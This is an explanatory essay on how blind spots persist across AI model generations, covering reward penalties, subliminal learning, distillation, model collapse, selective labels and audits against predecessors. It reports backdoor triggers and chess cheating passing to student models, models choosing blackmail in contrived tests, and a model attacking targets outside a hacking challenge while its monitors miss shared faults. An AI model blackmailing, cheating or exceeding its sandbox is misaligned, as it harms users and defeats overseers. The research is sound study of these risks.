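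A developer could instead keep the first reference and lower β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares this with resetting the reference before each new round. Under the odds rule, using β/i in round i with the original reference ideally gives the same result as resetting. In practice, resets worked better than either this schedule or a weaker penalty from the start. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near the region where the reward model worked well in the previous round, while a weaker penalty lets it move away. In a summarization test with a small language model, longer training between resets also gave better results for the same KL divergence.

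That is a good argument for resets over a low β, but both give up the protection of a strong, fixed reference. With a fixed reference and Δr/β = 0.5, the optimum for the 1% habit is 1.6%, however long training lasts, and resets remove that limit.

A reset also makes lost behavior harder to recover. Suppose five rounds have cut the frequency of the kidney question to 0.17%, and the developer then corrects the reward so that asking scores 0.3 higher than answering immediately. With β = 0.1, one round against the original reference would raise the frequency to 29%. One round against the latest model would raise it to only 3.3%, because the penalty is now measured from a model that almost never asks the question.

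### Goblins in ChatGPT

A habit can also pass to later models when developers reuse a model's answers as training examples. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that spanned several generations of ChatGPT.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began to check for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

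The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. This was about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

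OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI applied this reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but as creature words became more common under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them.

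The reward favored playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model learned to mention goblins more often. Some of its answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit and could spread it further. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

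In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favored mentions of creatures and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although that model never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction there to suppress the habit.

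The case shows that a fault can outlast the feature that produced it, and by the time someone finds the cause, the next model may already have the fault. It is weaker evidence about how the habit reached GPT-5.5. The fine-tuning data is a plausible route, but OpenAI doesn't report training a version without those examples, so we can't tell how much of the habit came from them and how much from the reward.

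A verbal tic is also about the easiest kind of fault to trace. Employees recognized this one on sight and could search for the word, yet finding the cause still took several months. A dosing assistant's failure to ask a question would be harder to trace because there is no word to search for. Many dangerous behaviors may spread less freely, though, because developers train against them, whereas OpenAI had little reason to train its models against goblins. The goblin case shows that a fault can spread this way, but it doesn't show how often a dangerous one would.

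### Subliminal learning

Filtering out answers that contain "goblin" can work only if the habit shows in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a student model takes on a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait.

Feng, Springer and colleagues repeated the experiment in many variations in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). They instructed a teacher model to love cats, had it continue short lists of numbers, and kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the requested format. They then trained a fresh copy of the same starting model, without the instruction, on those answers. In the strongest of these runs, the student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time.

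The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) recounts that in the original experiments, a preference for owls passed between models with a shared base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Inside the teacher, the instruction to love cats acts much like a *steering vector*, a fixed set of values added to the model's internal activity. Adding it makes the model talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers the model picks. A student with the same internal structure can best reproduce those numbers by learning a similar vector, which also makes it love cats. In a different model, the same slight changes in the numbers correspond to something else.

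Their experiments support this account. When they removed the vector from the teacher but left the instruction in place, the trait almost completely failed to transfer. When they added the vector without the instruction, the trait did transfer. The account also predicts which traits will fail to transfer. For four animals, including rabbits and giraffes, adding the vector did not change the model's preference for the animal, and students didn't acquire that preference either.

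### How fragile the effect is

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in ordinary training. Most of the experiments use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The rank sets how many independent directions the addition can use to change each weight matrix. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. A student that had learned to prefer wolves named them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

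Feng and colleagues traced the peak at middle ranks to the use of one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest rank transferred the trait most strongly. Training all the weights on 25,800 lists gave a student that named cats only 3% of the time, but with 500,000 lists it passed on the trait strongly too. So the effect is not an artifact of LoRA, although full training needs far more data to produce it. The sensitivity to the prompt is a separate finding, and it means a test with the wrong prompt can miss an inherited trait.

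More surprisingly, using a KL penalty to hold the student closer to its starting point often made the transfer stronger. In a related setup, Feng and colleagues used DPO to train students on existing pairs of responses, selecting the pairs in which an instruction to love owls most increased the model's preference for the chosen response. At β = 0.02, students barely acquired the preference for owls. Raising β, which sets the strength of the penalty, from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the preference, even though the reference model didn't have it.

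Feng and colleagues hypothesize that these limits favor simple changes to the model, and that a preference for owls is a simpler way to fit the data than memorizing each example. They reported each setup at the learning rate that gave the strongest trait, so the results show how strong the transfer can get, not what a typical run would produce. Even so, the KL penalty increased the transfer of a hidden preference here, whereas it sharply reduced the general misalignment that Kaczér and colleagues studied.

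Dubiński and colleagues passed on more worrying traits than a love of owls in the same way. One teacher had a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only after a certain trigger. The teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and none with a man's name. Another teacher cheated at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the board. A student trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

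In both of these tests, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, using teachers that refused nearly every request containing a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text refused at most 3% of such requests, about as few as before training. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on ordinary instructions refused between 19% and 85.5% of the requests containing a trigger.

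Broader changes passed through text more easily. A small student trained only on number lists from a teacher that had practiced science questions scored 56.3% on similar questions, while a student of an ordinary teacher scored 47.4%. This may be because practice slightly changes many of the teacher's outputs, while a backdoor changes them only when the trigger appears. Training on text is therefore the safer choice for a developer who suspects a hidden trigger, but it doesn't keep out every trait. In the letter-counting test of Dubiński and colleagues, ordinary answers from a skilled teacher raised a student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, though none of the answers were about counting letters.

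### Faults that survive filtering

Using different starting models for the teacher and student doesn't always protect against hidden inheritance. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The report doesn't claim this for other model families. A related post, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, traces two of Gemini's faults largely to the teacher model behind the fine-tuning data: confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test. Removing the examples that showed undesirable behavior often worked surprisingly poorly.

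*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reproduced this kind of inheritance with public models. Teacher and student came from different model families, which mostly rules out subliminal learning. One teacher, a Gemma model, chose blackmail in the test almost every time. After training on its answers to 20,000 general prompts, a student did so in about 26% of runs, up from about 5%. Deleting the 844 prompts that involved role-play made no difference. When a better-behaved model answered those prompts instead, the rate fell to 8.7%.

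The second example shows why deletion can fail. A Qwen model often denied documented facts that the Chinese government disputes or censors. Only 4 of the 20,000 prompts involved such subjects, so a filter had almost nothing to remove, and the student still denied about 35% of the facts after filtering. An untrained student denied about 1%. Adding 660 relevant prompts with honest answers from another model lowered the rate to about 5%.

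Nobody yet knows what carries these traits. They may pass through subtle clues in the teacher's wording, or through a general attitude that extends to new subjects. They also don't always transfer, as a different student picked up almost no blackmail from the same teacher. Still, the results suggest that if a developer deletes the old dosing assistant's conversations with kidney patients, the student could easily learn the habit of answering immediately from the remaining conversations, since the assistant does the same in all of them. Replacing the deleted conversations with good ones would be a better remedy.

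### Model collapse

A model trained on earlier models' outputs can also lose behaviors. *Model collapse* is the decline in quality and variety that occurs when each generation of models trains on data from the one before. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) explain that common patterns usually become more common, rare ones fade, and the outputs grow more alike. Performance on rare cases drops early, while scores on a test made up mostly of common cases may still look fine.

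Chance alone can cause this. Suppose each new dosing assistant exactly reproduces the proportions in a sample of 100 responses from its predecessor. If a sample contains no kidney question, no later assistant will ask it. The chance that the question has disappeared is 13% after one generation, about 53% after five and about 70% after ten. Eventually only one response remains, and there is a 2% chance that it is the kidney question. A sample of 10,000 would preserve the question for a very long time, but a behavior that appears once in 10,000 responses would still have a 37% chance of being lost in the first generation.

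Common ways of generating text speed up the loss. Developers often lower the sampling *temperature*, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If the choice between asking and answering depends on one token, a temperature of 0.7 cuts the kidney question from 2% of responses to about 0.4%. If the next model copies that rate and also generates its data at 0.7, the question falls to about 0.04%. This drop isn't due to chance, so a larger sample wouldn't prevent it.

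Adding human data in each round counteracts both effects. Let λ be the share of the training set that comes from the current model, and let h be how often the human data contains the kidney question. If each new model copies its training set exactly, then

new rate = (1 − λ) · h + λ · current rate

If human doctors ask in 20% of their conversations and λ is 0.9, the assistant's rate rises from 2% to 3.8% after one round and to about 14% after ten. With λ = 1, nothing moves it toward the doctors' rate.

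It also matters whether old data stays in the training set. As a simple case, let each generation estimate an average from n data points and then generate n new points around its estimate. If each generation uses only the newest points, the variance of the error after G generations is G times what it was after the first. If each generation uses all the points so far, including the original human ones, the variance is multiplied by

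1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the factor is 10 in the first case and 1.55 in the second. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after this limit and argues that the benefit of keeping the original data is general. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise concludes that accumulating data prevents collapse rather than delaying it.

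*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic but compatible with these findings, because it measures something different. The more optimistic papers test whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixed training set with an equally large one that contains only real data. It proves, for a simplified kind of model, that the mixed set generally leaves the model worse off unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. *Position* (2025), a paper on the confusion around the term "model collapse", adds that the share of real data may fall toward zero without errors growing out of control, provided that the old data stays in the set. Developers can therefore limit the damage by keeping the human data, but model outputs that differ from good human data still do some harm.

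Keeping every old output would also keep the goblins in the data. A developer can keep all the human records and still drop or replace answers from models with known faults. But the human records preserve only what the people in them did. For the doctor who always had the patient's chart open, h is zero, and adding more of her conversations makes the question rarer in the data.

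## Data that can show what the earlier policy missed

More conversations from the doctor with the open chart would not show what happens when somebody asks about kidney function. Every log of decisions has this gap, because it records outcomes only for the actions someone took. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named the difficulty and illustrated it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system therefore come from the decision system it is meant to improve.

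### Why a longer log does not help

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications and approves 250. Of those borrowers, 125 repay and 125 default. An analyst compares two crude models, one that predicts everyone will repay and one that predicts everyone will default. In the bank's records, each model is wrong 125 times out of 250. Their errors over all applicants also depend on whether the 750 people who never got a loan would have repaid, which the records don't show.

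| What the 750 rejected applicants would have done | Errors of "everyone repays" | Errors of "everyone defaults" |
|---|---|---|
| All would have repaid | 125 of 1,000 | 875 of 1,000 |
| All would have defaulted | 875 of 1,000 | 125 of 1,000 |

The bank's records are identical in both rows. With 100,000 applications, every count would be a hundred times larger, and the analyst still couldn't tell which model is better. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses the same proportions to show that even unlimited records from one process may not be enough to rank two models.

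*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats selective labels as a kind of missing data. Statisticians often correct for missing outcomes by giving more weight to approved applicants who resemble rejected ones. Corrections like this assume that the recorded facts account for who got a label. A loan officer breaks that assumption by turning someone down after a bad interview that the file doesn't mention. Weighting also can't help with a kind of applicant who never got a loan, because there are no outcomes to weight. In the lending data that Mansouri studied, 180,903 of 390,644 applications had recorded credit scores below 660, and none of those led to a loan.

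The gap is harder to notice when a database fills it automatically. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study medical records that count untested patients as healthy. Suppose 14% of each of two groups have kidney disease, but doctors test a random 60% of one group and 20% of the other. The records will show disease in 8.4% of the first group and 2.8% of the second, and a model trained on them may recommend even fewer tests for the second. Chang and Wiens correct for this by estimating each patient's chance of being tested, but this doesn't work for patients whose chance is zero.

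For the dosing assistant, some of the missing outcomes already exist. A laboratory or another hospital may know how patients did on the standard dose. But nobody has a record of how a conversation would have gone if the assistant had asked about a patient's kidneys, so somebody has to ask to find out.

### Decision makers with different habits

Sometimes somebody has already taken the action that the earlier policy avoided. If a court assigns cases at random, a defendant whom one judge would jail may come before a more lenient judge who releases him. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compares judges with an algorithm, and these differences in leniency allow a simple version of that comparison. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants, and the algorithm picks more people to jail from that group until only 80% of all defendants would remain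 free. Because the judge actually released everyone in the group, the analyst knows what each of them did, and can compare the 80% the algorithm would leave free with the people released by a judge who frees 80%.

According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's policy digest *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using the algorithm's predictions to decide whom to detain could reduce failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number detained by 42.0% without more failures to appear. Both figures involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so they depend partly on estimates of whether those people would have come back to court. The simple comparison avoids such estimates, but it can only show that a lenient judge released the wrong people, not that someone whom every judge jails would have come back.

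Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, worked out what this kind of variation can reveal. Let Z be the decision maker, let D be 1 if the decision produces an observed outcome, and let Y be 1 if that outcome is a default. Among applicants with the same recorded facts X,

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(D·Y, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

where Cov, the covariance, measures how two quantities vary together. With two decision makers, the formula divides the extra defaults that the lenient one finds by the extra loans that person makes. Suppose a strict officer lends to 40% of applicants, and 2% of all the officer's applicants default. A lenient officer lends to 70%, and 8% default. The formula gives a default rate of (8 − 2)/(70 − 40) = 20% for the whole population.

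This requires the officers to see similar applicants, which random assignment ensures, and to differ in whom they approve. Every applicant must have some chance of a loan, and the officer may affect the recorded outcome only by granting or refusing one. The choice of officer changes some applicants' chances of a loan more than others'. The last condition, which is much harder to satisfy, is that the unrecorded reasons for this difference are unrelated to the risk of default. Chen and colleagues prove that, given the other conditions, the formula is correct exactly when this one holds. In the example, 20% is right only if 40% of the people the lenient officer rejected would have defaulted, which nothing in the data confirms.

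Without the extra condition, the data give only a range for the true default rate. The rate is at least the largest share of all applicants that any one officer approved and who then defaulted. It is at most 100% minus the largest share that any one officer approved and who then repaid. Here the range is 8% to 38%, and both limits come from the lenient officer. An officer with quite different approval criteria might narrow it.

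Chen and colleagues tried both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers and hid the outcomes of everyone those officers rejected. Models trained on the ranges were more accurate than models trained with the exact formula, even when the formula's conditions held. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the formula's ratio is hard to estimate, which gives developers another reason to prefer the ranges.

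Differences between experts' habits can't help with cases that all of them decide the same way. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. They propose using the experts' agreement as the missing label. If a model predicts that a case had less than a 5% chance of having its outcome observed, the training set records what the experts evidently believed.

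The method was tested on data from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. In one test, some of the labels were invented so that the workers' confident dismissals were always correct, and the method fixed a model that had done badly on those cases. With the real labels, it made almost no difference to overall performance, probably because the workers had dismissed few calls so consistently.

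De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a misconception or a bias. This is a serious problem for the dosing assistant. If every doctor in the data answers without asking about kidneys, the method would wrongly label the question unnecessary and add that label to the training set.

### Bounds on what stays hidden

When the missing outcomes can't be recovered, a developer can still calculate how much they matter. Mansouri does this by assuming that, among people with the same recorded facts, the odds of a bad outcome differ by at most a factor of Γ between hidden and observed cases. If half of the observed cases go badly and Γ is 2, between one third and two thirds of the hidden cases do. The method uses this limit to calculate a range for a model's average loss in its worst cases, such as the worst 5%.

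In simulations with Γ = 2 and losses between 0 and 1, increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 records narrowed the range from 0.614 to 0.147. But 0.095 of the remaining width came from the hidden outcomes, and that part didn't shrink as the data grew.

Recovering well-chosen outcomes was far more effective. Mansouri's rule favors cases whose outcome is uncertain, would greatly change the loss, and is cheap to obtain. On real loans whose outcomes Mansouri had masked, recovering about 16% of the hidden labels by this rule removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity at a fixed loss threshold. Recovering the same number at random removed 16%.

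The value of Γ has to come from outside the records, and too low a value gives false confidence. The masks in this experiment had a true Γ of 3. When Mansouri assumed a Γ of 1, which treats hidden and observed cases as alike, the method ranked the models in all 120 comparisons and got 16 wrong. With Γ set to 3, it ranked 37 pairs correctly and left 23 undecided in the 60 comparisons of the worst 5% of losses.

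Some questions need no such limit. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether an alternative yes-or-no rule beats the current one. They make the assumption most favorable to the current rule, that each missing outcome would have proved it right. If an alternative still makes fewer errors for each of two groups, without widening the gap between their approval rates, that result holds whatever the missing outcomes are.

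Under that assumption, an alternative policy can be credited with improvements only for people whose outcomes are known. Suppose the bank could have identified in advance a group of 60 borrowers, 50 of whom defaulted. Rejecting all 60 would have prevented 50 errors and caused 10. But applicants the bank wrongly rejected add nothing to the case for changing its policy, and the theory excludes any kind of person for whom no outcomes exist. So this approach can use existing records to prove that some of the earlier policy's actions were mistakes, but it is little help in showing where the policy wrongly failed to act.

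### Outcomes in other records, and reports of harm

Mansouri describes hospital patients who later need care outside the hospital's network. The hospital doesn't know what happened to them until someone links its records with those of the outside providers. Linking dosing conversations to laboratory and pharmacy records would likewise show who got too high a dose. This requires permission to use the records, a reliable way to match them, and enough time for late harms to appear. The linked records would also reflect the uneven testing that Chang and Wiens describe, since someone who doesn't know they have kidney disease may never have been tested for it.

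Other outcomes can never be observed. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors limited or withdrew life support, or another medical crisis intervened, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated how likely recovery would have been.

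Two of the study's neural networks ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well, with AUROC scores of 0.882 and 0.884 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For the patients without known outcomes, however, one network's predictions were 41 percentage points from the experts' average estimate, while the other's were 5 points away. Comparing only how well the networks ranked patients with known outcomes would not have revealed this difference.

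The network that agreed with the experts was much less accurate as a result. By the usual measure of squared error, its probabilities for patients with known outcomes were worse than giving everyone a 50% chance. Agreement also doesn't make a prediction correct, since doctors who expect a poor recovery may withdraw treatment, and the patient's death then appears to confirm their view. Shen and colleagues treat the experts' estimates as evidence of what experts believe, and note that collecting them takes substantial clinical effort.

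Reports of harm and near misses are much easier to collect, and one confirmed report is enough to prove that a blind spot exists. A near miss might be a pharmacist stopping a wrong dose before the patient takes it.

Reports don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many harms go unreported. Twelve reports could represent 24 harms if people report half of them, or 240 if they report one in twenty. Two independent channels allow a rough estimate of the total. Suppose pharmacists report 30 wrong doses, a review of hospital admissions finds 20, and 6 appear in both. The pharmacists caught 6 of the 20 cases in the review, or 30%, so their 30 reports suggest about 100 wrong doses in all. The estimate will be too low if both channels tend to pick up the same obvious cases, and neither will pick up a harm that nobody connects with the assistant.

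### Corrections and demonstrations

An expert can find errors before they reach a patient, but how well this works depends a lot on whether the expert performs the task or watches the system perform it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared the two approaches in simple games. They trained agents in one version of each game, then moved them to a version with a feature they could not perceive.

In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The altered version has some bad fruit on the right half of the screen, and the agent loses 100 points if it is directly beneath it. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes and learns to fly high before swooping down. In the altered version, it loses 100 points for flying high near certain copper pipes. The agents couldn't tell bad fruit from good or copper from steel.

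An expert who could perceive everything then gave feedback in one of five forms. In the first two, the expert looked at randomly chosen situations and either judged the agent's intended action or showed the right one. In the next two, the expert played a whole game as a demonstration, either without a review or with one afterward, in which the expert judged the agent's intended actions wherever they differed from the expert's own. In the fifth, the agent played and the expert interrupted whenever it did something unacceptable.

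This feedback is noisy. Moving under a fruit may be fine on one occasion and disastrous on another that looks the same to the agent. Seeing only what the expert did adds more noise, because an action that differs from the expert's isn't necessarily wrong. To estimate the true labels, the researchers used the Dawid–Skene algorithm. It starts with the average label for each situation, uses those averages to estimate how often labels are wrong, revises its estimate for each situation, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Where the expert judged the agent's own actions, the researchers added the constraint that a safe situation never gets an unfavorable label.

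The researchers then trained a classifier to predict blind spots in situations without feedback. This can work only if blind spots are related to something the agent does perceive, such as the side of the screen. Blind spots are rare, so they repeated examples of them in training and used held-out data to set the threshold for a warning. During play, the agent asked the expert for help whenever the classifier gave a warning.

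The table shows the results with a lenient expert, who objected only to seriously harmful actions. An F1 score of 1 means the classifier found every blind spot with no false alarms.

| Feedback | Catcher: F1 in new situations | FlappyBird: reward | FlappyBird: how often the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments in random situations | 0.700 | – | – |
| Expert's actions in random situations | 0.833 | – | – |
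| Demonstrations alone | 0.274 | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations with review | 0.152 | −373 | 5% |
| Corrections | 0.520 | −125 | 14% |
| None, agent never asks | – | −316 | 0% |
| None, agent always asks | – | 13 | 100% |

Feedback in random situations produced the best classifiers, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a person to provide it. Among the realistic forms of feedback, corrections worked best. Demonstrations with a review made the FlappyBird agent perform worse than if it had never asked for help.

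In Catcher, for example, a good player moves away from bad fruit early, so the demonstrations contain only positions far from it. In the review, the expert confirms that moving toward the fruit is still acceptable from that distance. The agent then moves closer, into positions that no demonstration covered. With corrections, the agent comes close before the expert steps in, so it gets feedback where its errors occur. Demonstrations without a review did better than reviewed ones because the agent treated every difference from the expert as a warning and so asked for help earlier.

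With a strict expert that accepted only the best action, the advantage disappeared in Catcher. Demonstrations and corrections all scored between 0.45 and 0.48, because the expert interrupted as soon as the agent left the expert's path. A corrector therefore has to let the system go somewhat wrong, which is safe only if someone can reliably stop it in time. The explanation is convincing, but the experts were trained programs and the games were simple, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems.

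The same applies to the doctor with the open chart. In her own conversations, she never asks about the patient's kidneys and never gives a wrong dose. But if she reviews the assistant's draft replies with the chart open, she will catch a standard dose meant for a patient with failing kidneys. Her corrections are useful because she has the chart, the same extra information that made her demonstrations misleading. However, she may just write in a lower dose, which the assistant could not have worked out from the patient's message. The developer should therefore ask her to record what information the assistant lacked as well as the right answer.

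### Small trials and newly written cases

Corrections can show that an answer is wrong. To measure whether a different policy would do better, a developer can assign it to some conversations at random. Unrecorded differences between the two groups then tend to balance out, which no analysis of old logs can ensure. But trials can be slow, and people may not use what is being tested. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-year trial of a student advising program that raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. In an earlier pilot study, randomly chosen caseworkers got software that recommended programs for job seekers, but they largely ignored it, so the study could reveal little about whether the recommendations were good.

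Developers also need to limit the possible harm. Asking about kidney function delays the answer but is rarely dangerous, so a developer can reasonably assign it at random. Giving the standard dose to patients known to have failing kidneys would be indefensible, even if the results were informative. In the dosing trial, a pharmacist can check every dose in both groups before the patient takes it. The developer then counts the doses that needed changing, so no patient has to be harmed to produce a result.

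When good practice clearly requires an action, a developer can test for it without waiting for real patients. Pharmacists who haven't seen the logs can write test cases from drug labels and treatment guidelines, much like the list of required actions used to check an inferred boundary. Writing these cases takes experts' time, and the cases don't show how common a situation is. They can also be too easy, since a made-up patient who mentions having kidney disease makes the right answer obvious, but most real patients with the disease don't know they have it. If the pharmacists use the old assistant to draft the cases, the cases may repeat its omissions.

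### Choosing sources for the dosing assistant

It makes sense to start with the sources that take the least effort to use, because a single confirmed error proves the fault. The sample sizes below assume that 14% of patients have kidney disease and that the current assistant asks about it 2% of the time.

1. **Written cases.** Pharmacists who have not seen the logs write 20 cases for each situation that calls for a question. If the assistant fails in at least 14% of cases of one kind, 20 cases have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure.

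2. **Linked records.** The developer links old conversations to laboratory results until they include 300 patients with reduced kidney function. That takes about 2,140 patients with a result, or 5,360 conversations if only 40% of patients have had a recent test. If none of the 300 came to harm, the true rate is probably below 1%. Patients without a result may differ from the others, so the developer also offers tests to a random 200 of them, which would estimate their rate of kidney disease to within about 5 percentage points. Any further tests should go first to patients whose dose would change most with the result, as Mansouri's rule suggests.

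3. **Corrections.** Pharmacists with charts and recent test results review 200 draft replies before patients see them. About 28 of these patients will have kidney disease, and about 27 of those would have received the standard dose without a question. If the developer assigns the replies to several pharmacists at random, differences between them will show what the less careful ones let through.

4. **A trial.** Half the patients get the current assistant and half get one that always asks, with a pharmacist checking every dose. Suppose asking reduces wrong doses from 13.7% to 4%, and not to zero, because some patients have no test result. About 130 conversations in each group would then give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the pharmacists miss one wrong dose in twenty, about one will reach a patient during the whole trial. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 13.7% to 10%,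 would take about 1,190 conversations in each group.

5. **Reports after release.** The developer keeps at least two separate channels open, such as pharmacists' reports and a regular review of hospital admissions, and compares the cases they find.

These numbers are manageable because kidney disease is common. For a condition that affects one patient in a thousand, finding 300 patients would take about 300,000 ordinary conversations. The developer would do better to recruit through a specialist clinic, though patients there may be sicker than others with the condition and more likely to know they have it.

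## Auditing for inherited blind spots

Even with good data, an audit that only checks whether the new model is no worse than the old one will miss the errors they share. If the old dosing assistant gives the wrong dose to 137 patients in a thousand and its successor does the same, the difference is zero and the successor passes. A larger test would measure that difference more precisely, but the successor would still pass.

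The same thing happens when the successor improves. Suppose the old model fails 157 test questions and the new one fails 150, with 137 failures in common. The shared failures cancel out, so the comparison depends on the 20 questions that only the old model failed and the 13 that only the new one failed.

### What a comparison with a predecessor shows

Developers usually publish a *system card* with a new model, describing how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra mainly with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the largest comparison, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had both models write a new one. An automated monitor then rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without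 approval.

Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. If the flags are independent, uncertainty from chance alone puts the true reduction between about 30% and 69%. The comparison also showed that Astra did worse in one category, receiving more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

This is good evidence that Astra does less of what the monitor can recognize. But misbehavior that both models share and the monitor misses would not appear in either count. If each model had also committed 500 such acts, the real totals would be 573 for Sol and 534 for Astra, a drop of only 7%. The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehavior than Sol's. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect weaker detection.

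The tasks are also limited because OpenAI fixed each conversation up to the final turn, so Astra faced only situations that earlier models had reached. Other test sets in the card also start from earlier models. OpenAI built its difficult safety conversations around cases that existing models handled badly, and its factual test from answers that users had flagged as wrong. Such tests can show that a known fault has become rarer, but they don't include faults that nobody noticed.

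The card also includes outside tests, including one in which the UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by trying to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so its behavior in a real one is uncertain. Still, the result shows a serious fault without any figure for Sol, because the testers had their own standard of acceptable behavior.

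The verdict can also depend on which predecessor a developer chooses for comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model showed slightly more misaligned behavior than Claude Opus 5 but less than Claude Mythos 5. Separate results for each category are more useful than one overall verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model improved on Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but got worse in those about tracking and surveillance.

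### When the judge shares the fault

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are faulty. A judge with 80% sensitivity detects 80% of faulty answers, so it finds 40. If the judge cannot detect 60% of the 50 faulty answers, it can find only 80% of the remaining 20, or 16. The measured fault rate is then 1.6% instead of the true 5%.

Correcting for the judge's 80% sensitivity won't fix this if the developer measured that figure on other kinds of fault. The corrected estimate is 16/0.8 = 20 faults, which still leaves out 30.

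A second judge with the same blind spot makes the wrong estimate look more reliable. If each judge finds 16 of the 20 visible faults and their misses are otherwise independent, both find about 12.8 of the same faults. The estimate used for two reporting channels then gives 16 × 16/12.8 = 20 faults again. Two judges with no shared blind spot would together find about 48 of the 50.

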